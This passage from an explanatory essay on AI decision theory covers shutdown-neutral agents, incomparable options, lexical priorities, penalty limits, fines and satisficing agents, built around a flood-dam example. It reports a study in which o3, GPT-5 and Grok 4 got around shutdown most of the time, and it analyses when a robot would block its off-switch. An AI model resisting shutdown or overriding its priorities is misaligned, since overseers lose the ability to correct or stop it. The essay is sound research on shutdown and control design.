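All three policies are perfectly useful by the measure, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has. But the neutral agent gives up 4.5 coins on average, and if the long episode offered 1,000 coins, it would give up almost 500. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. That reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes him more likely to go to jail.

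Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. How much this difference matters depends on the job. With two possible lengths, a neutral agent loses at most half of the coins it could have collected, but with more lengths it can lose more than half. A robot whose shift always ends at six loses nothing, because it can't choose how long it runs. A system that manages a river for decades might lose a great deal, since much of its value comes from keeping itself running.

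Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this drawback. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to continue running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to, either because it treats the request as evidence of danger or because it cares about doing what people want. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. A system that cares about doing what people want would violate that assumption, but one that treats the request as evidence of danger could satisfy it and still stop, because it would now expect worse results from continuing.

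The evidence on whether current systems resist shutdown is mixed. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's prompt told them to allow it, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply.

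So clear instructions account for much of the result in these tests, which supports Thorstad's view. But Thornley's proposal is a safeguard for cases where training has failed to make a system care about such instructions. It is worth a large loss of performance only if that failure is fairly likely and neutrality would survive the training that failed to produce obedience.

### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

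Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify incomparable options. In his example of a self-driving car, the planner adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by testing, and nobody claims they are morally correct. For any two paths, either one has a better total or the totals are equal, so the planner can't represent the paths as incomparable.

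Developers can instead compute a Pareto frontier, which is the set of options that nothing else beats on every objective. Researchers did this for rules about how far to transport donated livers, and left the choice among the rules on the frontier to policymakers. But Wang points out that a frontier mixes hard choices with easy ones. In the valley, the frontier contains wait, modest, middling and large, although every reasonable λ ranks modest above wait and middling. A frontier also doesn't show which options are tied. If everyone agreed that λ was exactly 2/3, modest and large would be equally good, but the frontier would be the same.

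Randomness in an agent's choices is no better a sign of incomplete preferences, because ties and uncertainty about the facts can also produce it. Human choices are ambiguous too. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may have already preferred it, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking about it, and a system trained on her choice can't distinguish these cases. Benavoli and colleagues proved that forced choices between incomparable options can even look like mistakes.

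Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and requiring them to agree. If they conflict, the agent reports that the choice is hard. This is another use of a set of utility functions, and the table of dams shows how simple the method is. His argument therefore counts against agents that maximise a single score, but not against every system built from optimisers. He hasn't tested the proposal, and running many reward models would be slower and more expensive. The designers would also need reward models that differ only in ways people consider reasonable. If the models differ because some are badly trained, their conflicts will show where the training failed.

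### Choosing without a preference

An agent that recognises a hard choice must still decide what to do. Wang considers three options: the agent could defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or be allowed to form its own preference.

Chang favours keeping a person involved. This works for the valley dam, because such decisions are rare and the residents can spend a month discussing them. The system can rule out three options and show the residents the modest and large ones. The approach doesn't suit a car that has to choose a path at every moment, because handing a hard choice to a distracted driver may be more dangerous than either path.

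Random choice is quick and can be fair. Nobody would object to tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, but a farmer whose fields are about to be flooded could reasonably expect a better explanation than a coin toss. Wang adds that randomising weakens the link between an agent's reasons and its actions, which matters if we ever want to hold AI agents accountable, though he admits that most philosophers are sceptical about that. Timing also matters, because a car that tosses a new coin every tenth of a second to decide whether to pass an obstacle on the left or right may hit it. The car should choose one whole plan at random and follow it, as Petersen's rule allows.

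People can also resolve such a choice by changing what they care about. If Sartre's student thinks hard and decides to fight, Wang says, he remakes himself as someone who prefers fighting. Wang wouldn't say a program had resolved the choice if it set λ to 1 and kept it there, because that would be another arbitrary pick. He knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its objectives as people do, since existing methods for adjusting rewards follow a procedure that people designed.

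He is also unsure whether anyone should want it. An agent that can settle a conflict between welfare and caution for itself makes a decision that people may want to make themselves, and its later behaviour becomes harder to predict. It would also defeat the purpose of Thornley's agents, because a robot that reflected on short and long histories and committed to the long ones would again have a reason to block the shutdown button.

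## Priority orders, constraints and target levels

A designer who can't justify a value for λ, or even a range of values, can instead choose between dams by ranking the objectives in order of importance, setting a limit on the penalty, or setting target levels for both welfare and penalty. None of these rules requires her to state an exchange rate. But any rule that picks a dam also settles how much welfare the residents give up for a smaller penalty, and that tradeoff can be more extreme than any they would have agreed to.

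### Lexical priority

Under lexical priority, a lower objective counts only when options tie on all the higher ones, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share a first letter. If penalty comes first, the flood-planning system waits, because waiting has a penalty of 0 and every dam has a higher one. It would still wait if the small dam provided a thousand times as much welfare. If welfare comes first, the system builds the large dam, however high its penalty, so neither order selects the small or the medium dam.

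A lexical order is complete and transitive, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent one when both objectives vary continuously. Suppose penalty comes first and some utility function represents the order.

1. For each penalty level, take one outcome with welfare 0 and another with welfare 1. The second is better, so there is a gap between their utilities.
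2. The gaps for different penalty levels can't overlap, because every outcome with a lower penalty is better than every outcome with a higher one.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so each penalty level has a fraction of its own.
4. We can number all the fractions first, second, third and so on, but we can't do this with all the points on a line. There are therefore more penalty levels than fractions, which contradicts step 3.

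With only five options, setting λ = 5 gives exactly the penalty-first order: *wait* scores 0, *modest* −4, *clumsy* −20, *middling* −20.5 and *large* −30. But the difficulty remains for lotteries, which these scores don't rank in the penalty-first way.

Suppose the system ranks lotteries by average penalty, breaking ties by average welfare, and that it could also clear a drain, with a welfare of 1 and no penalty. It prefers clearing the drain to waiting, and waiting to the small dam. The continuity axiom requires some lottery between the drain and the small dam to be exactly as good as waiting. But any chance of the small dam raises the average penalty above 0, which makes the lottery worse than waiting, and without that chance the system is certain to clear the drain, which is better than waiting. The order therefore violates continuity, although it satisfies the other three axioms. This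 means a designer can avoid Harsanyi's weighted sums without giving up independence or unanimity.

### Tiny risks and slack

The main objection to lexical priority is that even a tiny risk to the top objective overrides everything below it. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above fetching coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a strict reading of this ranking might forbid the robot to drive.

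Almost everything a robot does has some effect on someone's chance of dying, so staying at home doesn't solve the problem. If one route carries a risk of 1.000 in a billion and another, an hour shorter, carries a risk of 1.001 in a billion, the robot takes the longer route. Exact ties between such risks are rare, so the lower-priority objective would hardly ever affect the choice. If the robot estimates the risks with a neural network, errors in the last decimal place could decide most of its choices.

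A natural fix is to treat small differences in the top objective as ties. But comparing options two at a time can then produce a cycle. Suppose the flood-planning system chooses by welfare whenever penalties differ by 4 or less.

| Comparison | Difference in penalty | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| Wait or modest | 2 | Modest |
| Modest or middling | 3.5 | Middling |
| Middling or large | 2.5 | Large |
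| Large or wait | 8 | Wait |

Tversky's participants had cyclic preferences for much the same reason. They overlooked small differences in the chance of winning but noticed a large one.

The designer can avoid the circle by measuring slack from the best available option. With a slack of 4, the system considers waiting and the small dam, and it builds the small dam. If a new law forbids waiting, the lowest available penalty becomes 2, so the system considers every option with a penalty of up to 6 and builds the medium dam. The system's choice changes even though the law only removed an option it wasn't going to take.

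A fixed threshold avoids both problems. The system can treat every penalty up to 6 as equally acceptable and compare those options by welfare alone. For risks, the designer must also decide what the threshold applies to. If a robot ignores any risk below one in a million on each trip, a million trips can carry a 63% chance of at least one death. A threshold for the whole fleet over a year would prevent this, but the robots would need to share a risk budget.

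### Putting shutdown first

Lexical priority is more promising when the top objective has only two levels, because ties are common in that case. Benavoli and colleagues apply it to shutdown and set three requirements. A robot must not block its shutdown when a person wants it off, and must not cause its shutdown when she wants it on. Its preferences about tasks must also be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

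The independence requirement means the robot's utility is the value of its shutdown state plus the value of its task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the other two requirements can then hold for every task only if the value of being shut down depends on what the person has asked for. The designer can arrange this by giving the robot a bonus for following the instruction. The bonus must exceed the most the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying.

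Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 25. The robot accepts shutdown when two tasks remain, since they are worth at most 20. When three remain, it blocks the button because it can then earn 30. No finite bonus is enough for every possible number of tasks. An infinite bonus would give an obedient robot no reason to do its tasks well, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5.

The proposed solution scores each of the robot's options with a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the robot follows the shutdown instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of the tasks it completes. The robot compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. Obeying and completing no tasks (1, 0) therefore ranks above disobeying and completing three tasks worth 30 in total (0, 30). If the robot obeys in both cases, (1, 5) ranks above (1, 3).

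Benavoli and colleagues favour building the shutdown level into the robot and learning only the task level from people's choices. If the training data don't record whether the person wanted the robot on or off, the robot learns whichever preference was more common. It might then shut down when people need it, or stay on when they don't.

They consider a shutdown instruction easier to rank first than "do not kill" because it is fairly clear and people can prepare for its effects. For example, a qualified pilot can stand ready to take over from an autopilot. Their model lets the robot choose directly whether to be shut down, but a real robot's actions often change only the probability that it will obey later. If it ranks that probability first, it may refuse to fetch the coffee because staying beside its operator makes it slightly more likely to hear a command. A designer could limit the rule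 to commands that the robot has already received, but the robot might then wander out of earshot.

Benavoli and colleagues also suggest giving the developer's instructions in the system prompt lexical priority over the user's instructions. Current models don't reliably follow this priority. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt. How to implement a lexical utility in an AI system is still an open question.

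### Five ranked objectives in one utility function

Nayebi describes a priority order that needs only ordinary numbers. In the simplest version, an AI assistant can act immediately and disable its off-switch, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. It also sends the person a message. The assistant has five objectives, and the weights here are illustrative.

| Objective | Possible values | Weight |
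|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 1 or −1 | α₁ = 10 |
| Keep the off-switch working | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 7 |
| Tell the truth | 1 or −1 | α₃ = 6 |
| Avoid side effects | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 5 |
| Do the task well | −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

The fourth objective is a form of AUP for an assistant that can't observe everything. It measures the average change in how well the assistant expects its auxiliary goals to be served. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five values. The weights must decrease down the list and satisfy three conditions, where c_min is the negative side-effect value closest to zero:

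α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₄ > 2B·α₅/|c_min|

If B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the weights in the table meet the conditions, since 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4. We can see what the conditions achieve by comparing the worst total the assistant can get by respecting a priority with the best it can get by violating it. When the assistant waits, it leaves the off-switch alone, so the second objective is 0.

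| Priority | Worst total if respected | Best total if violated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Tell the truth, after waiting | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Avoid side effects, after waiting and telling the truth | 15 | 14.5 | 0.5 |

No success at the task can make up for a violation. A single utility function can represent this order because all five objectives are bounded and Nayebi assumes that the side-effect measure takes finitely many values. If a side effect could be as small as 0.1, it would lower the assistant's total utility by only 0.5 with these weights, and the assistant would cause the side effect if doing so raised its task value from −1 to 1. If the measure could take any value between −1 and 0, no weights would be large enough to preserve the order, as one would expect from Debreu's proof.

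The weights still allow the assistant to trade honesty for task value. Suppose it must choose between two plans, one with a 10% chance of a false statement and a task value of 1, and one with no such chance and a task value of −1. A false statement lowers the total by 12, so the risk lowers the expected total by 1.2. The better task result adds 2, so the assistant takes the risk. A true lexical order would forbid this. Such a choice never arises in Nayebi's game, where the assistant can always replace a false statement with a true one. Outside the game, the willingness to take small risks keeps the assistant from being paralysed by them, but the designers have to justify treating one false statement as equivalent to losing 12 units of task value.

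Nayebi also allows for imperfect learning. If the learned total is never wrong by more than e, and the assistant's policy comes within d of the best possible total, the chance of a failure is at most

(d + 4e) × (1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5) = 3.2 × (d + 4e)

The denominators are the three margins in the table. With d = 0 and e = 0.01, the bound is 12.8%. Multiplying every weight by ten wouldn't lower the bound if the errors come from the five learned scores, because those errors would also grow tenfold. The bound also requires e to cover every possible history, including those unlike any in the training data. Developers can measure average errors on familiar cases, but a rare large error could invalidate the bound.

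The guarantee becomes much weaker over several steps, because breaking a priority now might bring rewards later. Each margin must then exceed

2 × (sum of the weights, with α₅ multiplied by B) × γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is how much the next step counts compared with the present one. The example's weights add up to 29 and its smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below 0.9%. According to Nayebi, suitable weights can satisfy the requirement up to a γ of 20% when c_min is −0.5. But raising the fourth weight means raising the three above it too, and this keeps the limit below 6%. In the AUP example with the off-switch, each step counted 99.6% as much as the one before. For such cases, Nayebi proposes clipping rewards to a smaller range.

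Even a perfect priority order doesn't make the assistant useful. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves every request. The assistant waits for her approval, tells the truth and then carries out a harmful plan.

### A limit on the penalty

A constraint removes unacceptable options, and another objective determines the choice among the rest. Suppose the designers tell the flood-planning system to maximise welfare with a penalty of at most 6. The limit rules out the large dam, and the medium one has the most welfare of the remaining options. Some residents wanted this compromise, which no value of λ would select.

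The result changes if the limit applies to the average penalty and the system may choose by lottery. The best policy is then a 2/3 chance of the large dam and a 1/3 chance of the small one:

average penalty = 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 2 = 6

average welfare = 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 6 = 8.67

This average is better than the medium dam's welfare of 7, but two times in three the valley gets a penalty of 8. That might be acceptable for a company that builds hundreds of dams and has to limit their total impact, but it doesn't help a farmer whose only field lies behind this dam.

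A limit on the average also breaks the independence axiom, as the engineer's coin toss between villages did. The limit forbids the large dam on its own, so the system ranks it below the small dam, but the system prefers a mixture of the two to the small dam.

The lottery corresponds to λ = 2/3, the value at which the large and small dams have equal scores. This implied λ is the extra welfare the system could get if it were allowed one more unit of penalty. If the limit rose from 6 to 7, for example, the chance of the large dam could rise to 5/6 and average welfare to 9.33, a gain of 2/3. Knowing λ isn't enough to reproduce the policy, because at λ = 2/3 the system has no preference between the small dam, the large dam and any lottery between them. It might therefore build the large dam for certain and exceed the limit.

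The implied λ also depends on which options exist. Suppose engineers design a levee with a welfare of 9 and a penalty of 5.

| Options | Best policy with an average penalty of at most 6 | Average welfare | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | Large 2/3 of the time, modest 1/3 | 8.67 | 2/3 |
| The original five and the levee | Levee 2/3 of the time, large 1/3 | 9.33 | 1/3 |
| The original five without large | Middling | 7 | 0 |

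When the levee is available, the system already gets a lot of welfare for a penalty of 5, so allowing one more unit of penalty adds less welfare. When the large dam is unavailable, allowing more penalty adds nothing, because the middling option already has the most welfare and stays under the limit.

Designers can fix λ, the amount of welfare a unit of penalty is worth, and let the total penalty vary with the options, or they can limit the total penalty and let λ vary. Overman and Bayati's method takes the second approach, adjusting λ until harm stays near a chosen rate. A limit is easier to justify when something changes sharply at that level, as when the hospital floods once the river reaches a certain height.

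When harm grows gradually, a limit is a poor description of what people want. The system has no reason to reduce the penalty once it is below 6, so it chooses middling over modest, accepting 3.5 more units of penalty for one more unit of welfare. It also tends to choose options close to the limit, where a small error in the estimated penalty can hide a violation. If middling's true penalty is 10% higher than the system's estimate of 5.5, it is 6.05, which is over the limit.

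### When a fine can replace a limit

A designer might also enforce a limit by subtracting a flat fine from any option that exceeds it. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, works out when this is as good as forbidding the option. Suppose the agent's own values for its actions can lie anywhere between −M and M, and the designer subtracts c from the value of every forbidden action. The agent is then certain to choose a permitted action if and only if

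c > 2M

In the worst case, the best permitted action is worth −M and a forbidden one is worth M before the fine. A fine of exactly 2M makes them equal, so the agent might choose either. If the agent's values have no upper bound, no finite fine is enough. Balogh illustrates this with a simulated agent that can bring a thirsty person water, for a reward of 3, or continue its own task. If the fine for neglecting the person is 10, the agent still neglects them once its own task is worth more than 13. With a fine of 1,000, the cut-off is 1,003.

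Suppose welfare in the valley always lies between 0 and 10. Subtracting 11 from the score of any option with a penalty above 6 then has the same effect as banning it. The large dam scores −1, the medium dam 7 and the small dam 6, so the system builds the medium dam. A utility function can therefore select the medium dam, as long as the deduction isn't proportional to the penalty. Its designers have to give up unanimity, as do the residents who prefer the medium dam to a lottery between the small and large dams.

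The fine also handles small risks more sensibly than a ban. If a plan has a welfare of 9 and a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, its expected score is 9 − 0.05 × 11 = 8.45, so the system prefers it to middling. Under a strict ban, it would have to reject the plan even if the chance were one in a billion. But Balogh's result covers only a fixed set of forbidden actions, and isn't a rule for choosing λ or enforcing a limit on an average.

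A finite penalty can be enough even when the agent's values are unbounded. Balogh describes a function that squeezes all of the agent's values into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, then adds 1 to the values of permitted actions. Every permitted action then scores above every forbidden one, and the permitted actions keep their ranking. This works because there are only two levels of priority. The designer has to squeeze the values after averaging over chance events, since squeezing first would change how the agent ranks gambles.

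Deciding which actions to forbid can be harder than enforcing the ban. In Balogh's simulation, someone may ask for water when the only water is poisoned and two steps remain. The agent has to replace the water immediately, because if it spends the first step on its own task, it can then only poison the person or leave her thirsty. An agent that checked only for immediate harm failed to replace the water, since working on its own task harms nobody in that first step. A ban also needs a fallback for when every action breaks it, and Balogh's agent then chooses from the least harmful actions.

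### Aiming for good enough

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best. If a welfare of 6 is good enough for the valley, the system may build the small, medium or large dam, but may not wait or build the badly placed one. The target doesn't determine which of the three permitted dams it should build.

If the target is turned into a utility function that gives 1 to any outcome with a welfare of at least 6 and 0 to the rest, an agent that maximises this function will try to make success as likely as possible. If the small dam has a 99% chance of reaching the target and the large one 99.9%, the agent builds the large one, and it might then take over the valley's concrete supply to gain another 0.01 percentage points. An agent that is satisfied with good enough would accept the small dam's 99% chance.

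*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that pursues targets instead of maximising an overall score. The agent tracks several quantities, such as the number of oranges and apples it has bought and the money it has spent, without assuming that more of any of them is better. A user gives it an aspiration set, which contains all the acceptable combinations of average totals. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit of either kind, at no more than €1 each. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

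The agent needs a model of its environment that includes every possible action and the probability of each result. It then works as follows.

1. Before acting, it finds a few reference policies whose average totals surround a point in the aspiration set. With two quantities, three policies are enough, and their totals form the corners of a triangle. The agent can achieve any point inside the triangle by mixing the three policies.
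2. In each situation, it picks one candidate action freely, for instance because the action seems safe. It also picks one candidate for each corner of the triangle, to correct the average if the free choice would push it off target.
3. For each candidate, it moves the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set fits within what the agent could still achieve after that action.
4. It gives the candidates probabilities that keep the average inside the original set, with as much probability as possible on the free choice.
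5. It draws one candidate, carries it out, observes the result and works out a new aspiration set for the next step.

With a single quantity, the triangle becomes a line between the lowest and highest averages the agent can achieve. Suppose the target is an average welfare of exactly 7 and the free choice is the small dam, with a welfare of 6. The agent can raise the average to 7 by building the small dam with probability 3/4 and the large dam, with a welfare of 10, with probability 1/4, since 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 10 = 7.

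Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's average totals fall in the aspiration set whenever that set overlaps the region between the reference policies. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, so the method remains practical for fairly large models. A weighted sum can't replace such a target in general, because a weighted sum is always highest at an edge of what the agent can achieve and the target may lie in the middle.

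The guarantee covers only averages. Suppose an agent has to supply a village with an average total of 8 units of water over two days. On the first day, a faulty pump delivers 8 units or nothing, with equal probability. On the second, the agent can deliver 0, 4 or 8 units. The basic method aims for 4 units on the second day in either case, so the village gets a total of 12 units or 4. The average is 8, but the agent could have delivered exactly 8 every time by sending nothing on the second day if the pump had worked and 8 units if it had failed. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce such variation, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

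Because the agent isn't trying to maximise anything, it can use its free choices for safety. One suggestion is to avoid situations in which the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or wanted to. Another is to stay close to what people usually do. Dima and colleagues advise against pushing even these measures to their extremes. They suggest that the agent choose at random with a preference for safer actions, and a quantilizer randomises for a similar reason. They present these criteria as heuristics, and the guarantee about averages doesn't show that an agent using them would be safe.

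The same freedom can lead to waste. Suppose the aspiration set for the valley requires an average welfare of at least 6 and an average penalty of at most 6. Choosing the medium dam or the badly placed dam with equal probability gives an average welfare of 6 and an average penalty of 5.25, so it meets the target. The small dam provides the same welfare with a penalty of 2, but the target gives the agent no reason to prefer it. The designers would have to add a rule against needlessly bad choices, or set a tighter target if they already know what is possible.

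The method also assumes a finite environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation. The proof of its speed doesn't count the search for reference policies, although in simulations with random environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. Dima and colleagues think reinforcement learning could find these policies in environments too complex to model exactly, and report encouraging preliminary results with a single quantity. The user still has to choose the aspiration set, and its shape determines which trade-offs the agent may make. A resident who can't say how much welfare a unit of penalty is worth may still be able to say which results she would accept, if she knows roughly what each dam would do.
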